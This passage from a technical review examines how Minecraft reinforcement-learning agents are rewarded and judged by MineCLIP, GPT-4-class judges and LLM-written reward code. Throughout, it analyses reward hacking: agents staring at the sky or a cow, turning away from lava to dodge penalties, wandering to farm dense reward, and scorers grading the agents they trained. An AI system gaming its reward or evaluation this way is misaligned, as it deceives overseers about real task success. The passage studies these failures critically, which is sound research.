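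COPL, which computes the target's size directly, had higher success rates than CLIP4MC on all four hunting tasks. Its episodes were shorter and its rewards had different weights, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But CLIP4MC scores the whole prompt, including the verb, which doesn't affect COPL's reward.

### Size, retrieval and reward

Jiang and colleagues tested whether CLIP4MC had learned to respond to size by collecting 5,000 steps of cow hunting and comparing each model's reward with the cow's largest size in the last 16 frames. They used a logarithmic scale for size, which gives more weight to differences between small targets. The correlation was 0.62 for the official MineCLIP, 0.66 for the retrained one and 0.81 for CLIP4MC.

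The swaps evidently had the intended effect. But the same method determined both the swaps and the sizes used in the test, so if it mistakes a brown horse for a cow, that mistake appears in both the training and the test. The official reward already depended somewhat on size. Cleaning the data raised the correlation by only 0.04, and the swaps raised it by another 0.15.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on retrieval, the standard test for models that match video and text. The model has to find a clip's transcript among 4,096 candidates, or find the clip that goes with a transcript. The model trained without the size filter ranked the right transcript first for 12.7 per cent of clips, and the model trained with the filter did so for 12.4 per cent. When finding clips from transcripts, they scored 14.1 and 13.1 per cent. Yet the model trained with the filter had the higher average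 on hunting cows. Ding and colleagues had found something similar in 2023, when their best reward model, which had an extra component for recognizing motion, scored 11.9 per cent on retrieval, below the 12.3 per cent of a simpler version.

These gaps are small. On 4,096 pairs, 0.3 percentage points is about 12 clips, so the results don't show that better retrieval makes a reward worse. Larger gaps in retrieval matched the agents' results. The random-sample model was the worst at retrieval, with 11.1 and 11.6 per cent, and also the worst on hunting cows. Retrieval scores can therefore identify a poor model but don't seem precise enough to choose between two good ones.

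Recognizing a cow helps MineCLIP match a clip to the right transcript, but a reward has to rank moments within a single hunt, and the cow may be visible in all of them. Nam and colleagues plotted MineCLIP's scores over demonstrations of successful play. Behavior related to the task scored high, but the moment that mattered most for success often didn't score highest. They suspect this is because the narration lags behind the action and because the training objective doesn't train the model to pick out the moment of success.

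### Why the same model scored 83.5 and 11.6 per cent

With the official MineCLIP, the success rate for hunting cows was 83.5 per cent for Fan and colleagues and 11.6 per cent for Jiang and colleagues, but the two groups trained their agents differently.

| | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | one for four animal tasks | one for each task |
| Prompt | "hunt a cow" | also names the plains and the sword |
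| Actions per step | one of 89 | one of 12 movements and one of 3 interactions |
| Memory | current frame and last action | recurrent network that keeps earlier information |
| Largest rewarded change in an action's probability per PPO round | 20% | 2% |
| Self-imitation | yes | no |
| Action smoothing | yes | no |

Self-imitation is probably the most important difference for hunting cows. An untrained agent seldom hits a cow, chases it and hits it again, and self-imitation lets it learn from a rare success many times. Jiang and colleagues left it out because their version of PPO already performed well, which was true of milking and shearing but not of hunting. The lower limit on changes in PPO may also have slowed their agents.

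However, Jiang and colleagues' agents had much higher average success rates on both sheep tasks. If Fan and colleagues simply had the better training method, their agents should have done better on sheep too.

One possible reason is that their agent trained on four tasks, two at a time, and part of its network was reset between the two stages. If the sheep tasks came first, the agent could have forgotten much of what it had learned about sheep while practising on cows. But agents with the hand-written reward did much better on sheep, so if they went through the same two stages, the order of the tasks can't be the whole explanation.

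Self-imitation doesn't guarantee good results either. Ding and colleagues used it in 2023, along with most of MineDojo's other training settings, and the official MineCLIP still had a success rate of nearly zero in combat. In the 2024 experiments, agents trained without self-imitation usually beat the spider. Ding and colleagues suggest that settings such as episode length may be responsible. A low success rate with MineCLIP therefore can't be attributed to the reward model until someone has also varied the training settings.

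### Jerky camera motion

Human players usually turn the camera smoothly, but an agent that is still learning doesn't. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a single action can turn the view by up to 60 degrees, so 16 frames of early play can look like a series of unrelated pictures. Fan and colleagues say this makes MineCLIP's reward much less reliable, because the model learned from videos of smooth human play. Constantly switching between actions also makes exploration harder, since some tasks require several attacks in a row.

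They added a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy. At each step, it compares the current action probabilities, π_t, with those of the two previous steps:

penalty = (KL(π_t ‖ π_{t−1}) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t−2})) / 3

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Suppose the policy chose "attack" with probability 0.8 and "forward" with probability 0.2 at each of the last two steps, and the two probabilities are now reversed. Each KL term is then 0.83, and the penalty is 0.55.

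This penalty applies to the action probabilities, not to the actions the agent takes. A policy that picks uniformly at random among the 89 actions at every step has a penalty of zero, although its camera jerks constantly. The penalty's reported weight is also tiny, at 0.0000001. PPO's bonus for acting more randomly has a weight of at least 0.005, which is at least 50,000 times as large. Unless the code scales these terms in some other way, the penalty could have had only a very small effect. Fan and colleagues report no comparison between agents trained with and without it.

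Jiang and colleagues left out the penalty, and their smallest camera turn was 30 degrees. The official MineCLIP still led their agents to milk the cow in most episodes, so jerky motion doesn't make the reward useless. But it might have contributed to the sky problem, because a clear sky looks much the same however the agent turns, so the clip stays steady. One could test this by comparing MineCLIP's scores for smooth and jerky clips of the same scene.

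Nam and colleagues smoothed the reward instead of the actions. Their agents started from VPT, the model trained on human play, and used MineCLIP as the only reward. They adopted DECKARD's rule of averaging the score and rewarding the agent only at a new maximum. In a short training run, this raised the average success rate over eight tasks from 33 to 42 per cent. With longer training, their agents reached 50 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for VPT without further training.

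When Nam and colleagues started from an untrained policy instead of VPT, the success rate in the short run fell from 42 per cent to zero. They say this is mainly because Minecraft skills are hard to learn from scratch with such an imprecise reward. An agent that starts from human play probably also moves its camera more like a human, which should make MineCLIP's scores more reliable, but they did not test this separately.

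## Judging creative tasks with the model that trained the agent

MineDojo's creative tasks have no coded success test, so Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP both to supply the agent's only reward during training and to determine which test episodes counted as successes. If an agent finds a behavior that gets a high score without accomplishing the task, both its reward and its reported success rate go up.

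The table shows those success rates as percentages. The agents in each column trained on a different reward, but the attention version of MineCLIP graded all of them.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Unadapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | 26.3 ± 32.6 |
| Find an ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | 9.9 ± 14.1 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
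| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The rates for holes and carpets in the first column are higher than any that Fan and colleagues' MineCLIP agents achieved on the eight programmatic tasks, where the simulator checked the result. These two tasks may be easier, since the agent starts with a shovel or a supply of carpets and doesn't have to chase anything. Much of this success is probably real, because agents trained on MineCLIP in Jiang and Lu's later experiments laid carpets and dug, though only one block deep.

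The comparison with unadapted CLIP is less convincing because the MineCLIP agents trained on rewards from the model that graded them, or from a version trained on the same clips, while the CLIP agents were graded by a model they had never trained on.

MineCLIP also picked the creative episodes that Fan and colleagues' twelve-task agent learned to imitate. The agent's success rate was 99.1 per cent for finding the portal, up from 37.4, and 95.1 per cent for finding the ocean, up from 33.4. Three runs at 98, 2 and 0 per cent would produce almost exactly the original ocean result of 33.4 ± 45.6, so one run may have supplied nearly all the ocean episodes. If so, the new agent learned to imitate whatever that run did to get a high score.

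### Checking MineCLIP against people

Fan and colleagues did test MineCLIP as a judge. For each task, people put together 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories (recordings of whole episodes). Fan and colleagues then turned MineCLIP's scores into verdicts:

1. They calculated a reward for every step and averaged it over the trajectory.
2. They divided the 200 averages into a high group and a low group by k-means clustering, which puts each number in the group whose mean is closer. This step doesn't use the human labels.
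3. They set a threshold halfway between the two group means. With means of 0.2 and 0.6, for instance, the threshold would be 0.4.
4. They counted every trajectory above the threshold as a success.

They compared these verdicts with the human labels using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of successes that pass, FP the number of failures that pass, and FN the number of successes that don't. The table gives F1 as a percentage. A score of 97.4 means about five mistakes in 200. A judge that passed everything would get 66.7, because half the trajectories were successes.

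| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Unadapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |

Both versions of MineCLIP agreed almost perfectly with the human labels. Unadapted CLIP did well on oceans and fairly well on holes, which Fan and colleagues attribute to both having similar textures in Minecraft and in real life. If they are right, CLIP was recognizing how a hole looks, not the act of digging one. That was enough to sort most of these trajectories, but an agent trained on CLIP's scores could also earn reward by looking at an existing hole.

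The CLIP results also show that a high F1 score on these trajectories doesn't guarantee a useful reward. On the ocean task, CLIP was almost as accurate as MineCLIP, yet agents trained on it succeeded in only 9.9 per cent of episodes, as judged by MineCLIP. On the hole task, they never succeeded. Perhaps they failed to raise their CLIP score, or raised it with behavior that MineCLIP didn't classify as success. The CLIP scores of their episodes would distinguish these explanations, but Fan and colleagues don't report them.

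MineCLIP performed worse on harder tasks. Fan and colleagues labelled 50 segments of YouTube video for each of five more tasks and tested whether MineCLIP could separate them from negative examples.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Unadapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |
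| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |

If the negative set also had 50 segments, a judge that passed every segment would beat both versions of MineCLIP on houses. Fan and colleagues describe the agreement with people as generally positive "though not perfect". The conditions also favoured MineCLIP, which had learned from YouTube videos of human players. No agent trained on these five tasks, so the test doesn't show how MineCLIP would judge an agent's clumsy attempt at a house.

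### When ten failures in a thousand pass

Even perfect agreement on the 200 trajectories wouldn't show that the 91.6 per cent for digging holes is right. People chose those trajectories, and Fan and colleagues don't say where they came from. Training makes an agent repeat whatever scores well, including any failures that the scorer mistakes for successes, so a kind of failure too rare to appear among 100 examples can become the agent's usual behavior.

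Suppose an untrained agent makes 1,005 attempts at digging a hole. Five succeed and 1,000 fail. The scorer passes all five successes, but it also passes ten of the failures, perhaps because the agent was standing at the edge of a natural pit. Suppose too that each round of training doubles the frequency of every passing behavior relative to the others. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Rounds of training | Episodes that pass | Episodes that succeed |
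|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 94% | 31% |

After ten rounds, the reported success rate is 94 per cent and the true rate is 31 per cent. Training favours failures that pass as much as it favours successes, so these failures remain twice as common as successes. If standing at a pit is easier to learn than digging, the true rate will be even lower. If the untrained agent never digs a hole, then after ten rounds 91 per cent of its episodes will pass and none will be successes.

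A test like Fan and colleagues' would probably not reveal this problem. The scorer in the example passes 1 per cent of failures, so on 100 failures it would wrongly pass one on average, for an F1 score of 99.5. There is a 37 per cent chance that it would pass none. On the untrained agent's attempts, where ten of the 15 episodes it passes are failures, its F1 score would be only 50.

The example assumes that some failures pass and that the agent can learn to repeat them. Neither is certain for MineCLIP on these four tasks. To find out, people would have to label episodes from agents that had trained against MineCLIP, without seeing the scores or knowing which agent they were watching. The most useful number would be the share of passing episodes that people reject. If that share grew between early and late training, the agents would be learning to exploit the scorer. Fan and colleagues had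 already collected 200 labels per task, so collecting another 200 would have been feasible.

### Holes and oceans scored by MineCLIP again

Jiang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested their model CLIP4MC on a creative task. They wanted to know whether a model trained to favour large targets could still teach an agent to dig a hole, which doesn't exist at the start. They trained one agent with CLIP4MC and another with the official MineCLIP, placed each on a plain with an iron shovel, and recorded 100 episodes of 200 steps.

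The creative tasks had no success test, so Jiang and colleagues used the official MineCLIP to measure each agent's average reward per step. As they expected, the agent trained on MineCLIP scored highest, since it had been trained to increase this same reward. The CLIP4MC agent scored lower, but well above an agent that acted at random.

The gap between the CLIP4MC agent and the random one is the more informative result, because one model trained the CLIP4MC agent and a different one graded it. It shows that CLIP4MC taught the agent something MineCLIP associates with digging a hole. But the two models share an architecture, and the official MineCLIP helped to select CLIP4MC's training data, so a view that wrongly scores high with one may well do so with the other.

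Fan and colleagues hadn't published their thresholds for converting the scores into success rates, so Jiang and colleagues calculated the rates for a range of thresholds. When the threshold passes about 90 per cent of the MineCLIP agent's episodes, close to the original 91.6 per cent, the CLIP4MC agent's pass rate isn't much lower. They speculate from this that the CLIP4MC agent would also have a high success rate. This is weak evidence, since any two agents have similar pass rates when the threshold is low enough to pass nearly every episode. An episode of 200 steps lasts about ten seconds at Minecraft's normal speed, so a person could have watched all 200 episodes from the two trained agents in a little over half an hour.

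MineCLIP can also be a poor measure for agents that have never trained on it. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that finds the moment in recorded human play most similar to its current situation and copies the player's actions from there. The paper compares it with three sizes of the VPT model, fine-tuned on the same kind of recordings, and with GAIL, another method of learning from demonstrations. The first two columns of results show average MineCLIP scores on two creative tasks. The last shows how often each agent found a cave, which was measured without MineCLIP.

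| Agent | Find ocean (score) | Dig hole (score) | Caves found |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, small | 20.25 | 20.80 | 15% |
| VPT, medium | 20.19 | 20.94 | 25% |
| VPT, large | 19.82 | 20.95 | 30% |
| GAIL | 20.30 | 20.20 | 0% |
| Search | 20.47 | 20.97 | 40% |

The ocean scores differ by at most 0.65, with standard deviations of around 1. GAIL has the second-highest score, although it never found a cave and completed none of the four programmatic tasks in the same study. Malato and colleagues remark that GAIL seems to do about as well as the others on creative tasks, but it's more likely that the average score doesn't distinguish the agents. If an ocean view scored 26 and everything else 20, an agent that saw the ocean for a tenth of the episode would average 20.6, only 0.6 more than an agent that never saw it.

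For caves, Malato and colleagues trained a small image classifier, which was correct on 97.9 per cent of held-out frames. An episode counted as a success if the classifier labelled 100 frames in a row (five seconds) as a cave. This rule filters out isolated mistakes, but the classifier could still mistake a dark forest for a cave for more than five seconds. They therefore checked unusual cases by eye, including agents in very dark places and agents that had dug a cave themselves, which the rules didn't allow.

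The cave task comes from BASALT, a Minecraft competition whose tasks, such as building an animal pen or a village house, have no reward function. Human contractors judged how successful the agents were and how human their behavior looked. This avoids scoring an agent with the same model that trained it, but the organizers have to pay people every time someone enters a new agent.

### GPT-4V as a judge of buildings

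General vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, offer a cheaper alternative. In *Creative Agents* (2023), Zhang, Cai and colleagues used GPT-4V to judge buildings. They objected that CLIP similarity has only "some unknown correlation" with the outcome of a task. Their four agents followed 20 instructions, such as "a huge Minecraft volcano built of ice". GPT-4V then used screenshots either to pick the better of two buildings or to score each one for correctness, complexity, quality and functionality.

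They compared GPT-4V's verdicts with those of 49 people. Its choice between two buildings matched the human majority's in 62.5 per cent of cases. Its total scores ranked two buildings in the same order as the human scores in 67 per cent of cases, and agreement on the four separate criteria ranged from 52 to 71 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V is reliable, but it agreed with the human majority in 62.5 per cent of comparisons, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Four agents make six pairs, so if each pair was compared once on every instruction, GPT-4V agreed in 75 of 120 comparisons. Chance would seldom produce that many, but a judge that contradicts the majority in three cases out of eight isn't much use for assessing a single building. Averages over many buildings were more consistent, with GPT-4V and the people ranking the same two agents first and second and disagreeing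 only about the order of the last two.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in people's taste in buildings. Screenshots also leave things out. One agent sometimes built solid houses with no room inside, which a picture of the outside can't show.

### GPT-4o and MineCLIP on the same videos

Minecraft Universe (MCU), a benchmark of 3,452 basic tasks, allows a direct comparison with MineCLIP. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) described a judge called AutoEval. The version they presented in 2025 uses GPT-4o. Before an evaluation, GPT-4o writes criteria for the task under six headings, including progress, use of materials and creativity. It then looks at every 30th frame of the video, cites evidence for each criterion, and gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

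To test it, Zheng and colleagues had 20 expert players watch pairs of videos of the same task and say which was better, or that they were tied or both bad. The videos came from agents and human players. The researchers kept the 236 pairs with a clear winner and measured how well each method predicted the winner. The table shows F1 scores.

| Category | MineCLIP | AutoEval with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
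| Survive | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Build | 45.0 | 85.0 |
| Craft | 44.0 | 62.0 |
| Mine | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Explore | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 34.6 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o did much better than MineCLIP overall, although they tied on mining. In the other four categories, MineCLIP scored below 50, which is roughly the score expected from guessing. Some scores are exactly 0 or 100, probably because those categories had few pairs, so the category scores are less reliable than the average. Two smaller models that anyone can download also beat MineCLIP when they replaced GPT-4o, averaging 60.0 and 71.4.

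MineCLIP's 34.6 here is consistent with the 97 to 100 that Fan and colleagues reported, because the tests were different. Fan and colleagues used it to separate successes from failures on four tasks, most of which end with something distinctive on the screen, such as a portal or a carpet. Zheng and colleagues used it to rank two attempts at the same task, where both videos may show the right objects, and guiding an agent is more like this kind of ranking.

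The abstract of *MCU* gives a higher figure for AutoEval, 91.5 per cent alignment with human ratings, averaged over the six headings. For task progress, the heading closest to success, alignment was 84.0 per cent. In a separate test with 227 ratings of single videos, GPT-4o's scores for progress had a correlation of 0.78 with human scores, compared with 0.83 between two people. For creativity, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.69. On these videos, GPT-4o agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, and for a sample of 30 videos it cost about an eighth as much as human rating.

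But Zheng and colleagues removed the pairs in which both attempts were bad. Those pairs could have shown whether GPT-4o gives failed attempts good scores, which is what matters most for reward hacking. They also built MCU so that researchers can use its scores to train agents. An agent trained that way would be judged by the model that trained it, like MineDojo's agents on the creative tasks, and the agreement measured on other agents' videos might no longer hold. GPT-4o also sees only one frame in 30, or about one every 1.5 seconds, so it could miss something the agent does.

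An agent that doesn't know its task can also get a high progress score. One version of VPT, which receives no instructions, averaged 0.75 on the navigation tasks, slightly more than STEVE-1, which does receive them (0.73). GPT-4o may have scored these runs correctly, because an agent that wanders will often come across a forest or a village. But a good score on these tasks isn't evidence that an agent followed the instruction.

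### Checking the state of the game

*MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) went back to judging success from the game's state. The benchmark divides each task into milestones, and code checks these after every step. One rule tests whether the agent holds enough of an item, and another tests whether it has entered a certain area. A third counts the objects inside a box-shaped region, which could in principle detect a hole by counting the blocks left in a patch of ground.

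Language models build both the scene and the rules, so this works for tasks that MineDojo had to treat as creative. MineDojo's simulator couldn't provide an ocean's location, but the rules can use the coordinates of any target the models have placed.

The models also make mistakes, so people watched a recorded attempt at each task and checked whether every rule measured what it was supposed to. They accepted 78 per cent of the tasks overall, but only 66 per cent of those with four linked steps. The 813 accepted tasks make up the benchmark.

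Ju and colleagues then asked people to rate how well Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful of the 18 models they tested, had completed its tasks. On a scale of one to five, episodes that passed every milestone averaged close to 4, and episodes that passed none averaged below 3. The human ratings therefore broadly match the milestone results, but the averages don't show how many passing episodes people considered failures.

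Ju and colleagues tested existing models and did not train any on the milestones, but they hope others will use the benchmark for training. The rules would then become rewards, and any loose ones would matter more. One rule checks only that the agent is near a target and facing it, so an agent could satisfy it just by walking up to the target and looking at it.

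## Combining the learned reward with a success signal, or replacing it with code

Researchers who train agents with MineCLIP usually add the simulator's success reward on programmatic tasks to encourage the agent to stop staring and finish the task. How well this works depends on the relative size of the two rewards and on whether the agent ever succeeds by chance. Other researchers have replaced the learned reward with code that reads the game state.

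### How large the success reward has to be

Jiang and colleagues trained their agents on programmatic tasks with the reward

r = r_env + c × r_clip

Here r_env is 100 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every other step, r_clip is the DIRECT reward from MineCLIP or CLIP4MC, and c is a weight. A milking episode lasts at most 200 steps. The table shows how much reward an agent would earn by staring at a cow for all 200 steps, if staring earns a DIRECT reward of 0.57 per step.

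| c | Discount factor of 0.99 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Milking the cow gives the agent a reward of 100 but ends the episode, so the agent gives up the remaining reward for staring at the cow. With c at 1 and no discounting, milking at once would yield less than staring to the end, and the best policy would be to stare until the last step and then milk the cow, for a total of about 214. Discounting removes the reason to wait, because each step of delay adds 0.57 but reduces the value of the 100 by 1 per cent, or 1.

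An agent that stares forever earns a discounted return equal to the reward per step divided by (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the success reward must therefore be at least 100 times the reward per step to outweigh this. The DIRECT reward is always below 1, so a success reward of 100 is just large enough at c = 1, no matter how inaccurately MineCLIP scores the view.

That holds for an agent that is sure to succeed. Suppose instead that the agent may fail, that each attempt takes ten steps during which it loses sight of the cow and earns nothing, and that it goes back to staring after a failure. With c at 1, an attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 11 per cent of the time, whereas with c at 0.1 a success rate of 0.6 per cent is enough. The smaller weight therefore helps most while the agent still rarely succeeds.

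An agent that never succeeds never receives the success reward of 100, so c only scales the rest of its reward and doesn't change which behavior earns the most. This happened to the agents that looked at the sky when told to hunt a chicken. They trained with c at 0.1 and a reward of 100 for the kill. Even if looking at the sky had earned them 0.57 at every step of a 500-step episode, the whole episode would have been worth less than 6. One early kill would have been worth far more, but their success rate was zero.

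Jiang and colleagues chose the weight by trying 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on milking and hunting cows, with each of their three reward models. A weight of 0.1 did best in five of the six experiments. They show only learning curves, so the size of its advantage is hard to judge. A weight of 1 probably makes staring too attractive for an unskilled agent, and a weight of 0.01 may make the guidance too weak compared with PPO's bonus for acting randomly.

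The result also casts some doubt on the COPL experiments, where MineCLIP's weight stayed at 1. The MineCLIP agents there might have done better with a weight of 0.1. (DECKARD's small multiplier serves the same purpose.)

### Adding the distance to the target

*RL-GPT* combines the MineCLIP reward with a second dense reward based on distance. The MineCLIP reward uses 31 negative prompts and needs only the screen, while the distance reward needs the simulator's lidar, which sends out imaginary rays and returns the name and distance of whatever they hit.

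For mining, the agent earns a reward of 2 per step when the target is closer than 1.5 blocks. When the target is farther away, the reward equals the reduction in distance since the last step. If the rays don't hit the target, the agent loses 2 per step.

If the two rewards have equal weight, the distance reward dominates near the block, because the MineCLIP reward can't exceed 0.97. An agent that wrongly gets a high MineCLIP score for looking at the sky would lose more distance reward, with the target out of view, than it gained. But the large reward for standing close can also discourage the agent from finishing the task. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 2 per step forever has a discounted total of 200, so a success reward of 100 would not be enough to make an agent finish a task if finishing ended the per-step reward.

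*RL-GPT* also gives the agent new actions. GPT-4 divides a task into parts, writes Python code for those it can program, and leaves the rest to PPO. Some of the code becomes a new action that the policy can choose, such as "attack 20 times". Even an agent that attacked on one step in three would make 20 attacks in a row only about once in 3.5 billion tries, a problem that neither MineCLIP nor a distance reward solves. The new action lets the policy make all 20 attacks with a single choice.

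The table compares the success rates (%) of *RL-GPT* with those of MineDojo's agent, which uses PPO and the MineCLIP reward, and a version of that agent with human-written crafting code. In these tasks, the agent first has to make its own bucket or shears.

| Task | MineDojo's agent | With crafting code | *RL-GPT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a stick | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Milk a cow | 0 | 46 | 85 |
| Get wool | not tested | 50 | 56 |
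| Get beef | not tested | 33 | 46 |
| Get mutton | not tested | 35 | 38 |

Adding only the code for crafting raised the milking success rate from 0 to 46 per cent with the same learned reward, so the reward wasn't the only obstacle. *RL-GPT* gained most on sticks, where the agent has to chop wood and the repeated attack matters. It was barely ahead on mutton, although it had the distance reward and code for finding the sheep. No experiment removes either dense reward, so their separate effects are unknown.

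One experiment in *RL-GPT* compares having GPT-4 write the reward function with having it write new actions. The average success rate was 41.8 per cent with the written rewards and 58.5 per cent with the new actions. Agents trained on the written rewards also got stuck in "dead loops" about twice as often, at a rate of roughly 0.6 compared with 0.3. The paper doesn't define the term, but it presumably means repeating the same behavior without progress.

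### A language model that writes the reward

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had more success with rewards written as code, perhaps because it let the language model revise its code after seeing agents fail. Li and Yang's group is different from the one behind LS-Imagine. Auto MC-Reward uses GPT-4 in three roles.

1. The designer reads a description of the task and writes a reward function in Python. The function can use the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and its past positions. It can also store data for later steps.
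2. The critic checks the code for errors, up to three times, and the designer corrects it.
3. PPO trains an agent on the reward.
4. The analyser reads data from ten failed episodes, suggests why they failed, and passes its advice to the designer for the next version.

The designer writes a sparse part, for reaching the goal or dying, and a dense part, for progress. Only their signs count:

reward = sign(sparse part) + 0.1 × sign(dense part)

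This means GPT-4 doesn't have to choose reward sizes, but it makes the dense reward much larger relative to the success reward than in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 0.1 at every step can collect a discounted total of up to 10, ten times the reward for success. The dense reward therefore has to be hard to earn without making progress.

### Looking up to avoid the lava

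In the search for diamonds underground, the first reward function rewarded movement, and the agent learned to walk back and forth. The analyser detected this, and the designer changed the code to reward places the agent hadn't visited. The agent was also dying in lava, so the next version penalized it whenever lava stayed in view. The agent learned to look up or down to keep the lava out of sight, which also kept it from exploring.

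The sky-watching agents had a reward from a neural network whose errors nobody could inspect. Here the reward code used exact measurements, but agents still learned to look away from the task because the code penalized them for seeing lava rather than for being near it. After the designer added a penalty for looking above the horizon or more than 45 degrees below it, agents learned to turn left or right instead.

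In the final code, lava in view subtracts 1 and a bad camera angle subtracts 2. Since only the sign counts, either penalty alone reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The correction works because turning sideways avoids both penalties, not because the second penalty is larger.

### Errors that the critic missed

The checks can miss errors, as a full log of one exchange shows. The first draft of the code looked up the agent's previous health before storing any value for it, which would have caused a crash, and the critic caught this. But the last line had the two weights swapped, so a step towards the diamond earned 1 and reaching it added only 0.1. The critic approved the function, even though its instructions contained the correct line.

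The log continues with the training of an agent, which had a success rate of 0.0 in the next test. The analyser blamed lava. It couldn't have found the swapped weights, because it doesn't see the code, and the lists of rewards in its data were empty. The designer added a penalty for lava, left the last line as it was, and the critic approved the function again. (The version that Li and colleagues print as their example for this task has the correct weights.)

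Their example for approaching a cow has a more interesting flaw. Its dense part adds 1 if the agent moved and subtracts 1 if it stood still, then adds 1 for getting closer to a visible cow or subtracts 1 for getting farther away. After taking the sign, the rewards are:

| Behavior | Sum | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| walking towards a cow | 2 | 0.1 |
| walking with no cow in view | 1 | 0.1 |
| walking away from a visible cow | 0 | 0 |
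| standing still with no cow in view | −1 | −0.1 |

An agent that wanders around an empty field earns as much reward per step as one that walks up to a cow. If reaching the cow ends the episode, as the step counts in the results suggest, the agent gets 1 for success but loses the reward from further wandering, which is larger when more than ten steps remain. The agent can also earn 0.1 every other step by walking back and forth in front of the cow, the same trick that the analyser had found in the diamond task.

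Agents trained by this method nevertheless reached a cow in 56.3 per cent of episodes. If the printed function is the one they trained on, they didn't find the policy that maximizes it. Training was short, at 256,000 frames, and a penalty kept the agents close to a policy that had learned from recorded play. Longer training might have exposed the flaw. Still, a reader can find the flaw in a page of code, but couldn't find a preference for the sky by reading MineCLIP's parameters.

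### Written rewards compared with MineCLIP

Li and colleagues compared several rewards on three tasks. All agents started from a model trained by imitation, and the first row shows that model without further training. Figures are success rates in per cent.

| Reward | Find diamond ore | Approach a tree | Approach a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (imitation only) | 38.9 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
| success only | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
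| MineCLIP | 40.5 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| written by GPT-4 | 45.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |

With only the success reward, agents searching for diamonds often got stuck looking up and couldn't break the blocks around them. MineCLIP was the second-best reward on every task, ahead of rewards for curiosity and for imitating good episodes. It helped a lot with trees and cows but hardly at all with diamonds, which Li and colleagues attribute to how similar everything looks underground.

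They call MineCLIP's efficiency "unacceptable" because it has to compare images with text throughout training, but they give no running times. Their own method calls GPT-4 only between rounds of training, so its overhead hardly grows with the number of game steps.

The comparison's cow-approaching task suits MineCLIP because an agent succeeds if the cow is in view and less than two blocks away, even if it then just stares at the cow. Li and colleagues also tested killing a cow, and their method raised the success rate from 13.3 per cent with imitation alone to 40.8 per cent, but they didn't run MineCLIP on that task. They also don't report the spread between runs, so the 4.7-point lead on diamonds may not be reliable.

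Another experiment on the diamond task suggests that the first draft of a written reward can make agents worse. With the designer alone, agents succeeded in 35.1 per cent of episodes, less than before reinforcement learning. Adding the critic raised this to 40.5 per cent, the same as MineCLIP, and adding the analyser as well raised it to 45.2 per cent. The analyser reads only the last 32 steps of an episode, about 1.6 seconds of play. That is enough to show an agent walking into lava but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, not to reveal longer failures such as circling. The analyser also reads only failed episodes, so it won't detect an agent that passes the success test in some unintended way.

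Li and colleagues also used the method on the full task of obtaining a diamond from scratch, improving the agent's ability to gather logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds. In forests, the success rate rose from 28.8 per cent with imitation alone to 36.5 per cent. On plains, where trees are scarce, it rose from 0 to 28.1 per cent.

The finished agent sees only the screen and its position, but its training used much more information from the simulator. The imitation data came from GITM, a scripted agent that reads the simulator's lidar and surrounding blocks, and the reward code needs distances that a player can't read off the screen. To reward killing a cow, Li and colleagues had to supply two more variables, for damage dealt and animals killed. A task such as building a house would need variables that describe a house, which is the problem MineCLIP was meant to avoid.

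### What recent agents learn from

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The recordings include the players' mouse and keyboard actions and a log of game events. Dreamer 4 uses neither video-text scores nor written reward code.

The agent first learns to predict how the game will look after each action, which gives it a simulated version of Minecraft called a world model. It then learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as obtaining a log. A part of the network called the reward head learns to predict the sparse rewards for these tasks, which come from the event log. Finally, the agent practises inside the world model, using rewards from the reward head. It never plays the real game during training.

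The reward head is also learned, but unlike MineCLIP, it predicts whether the game would record an event. So looking at a tree should earn nothing unless the reward head misclassifies the view as one where the player has just obtained a log.

The agent could still exploit errors in the reward head or the world model. Hafner and colleagues discourage this by penalizing the agent for straying far from the imitation policy. They also leave the selected successful recordings out of the world model's training at this stage, because including them would make the model predict success too often.

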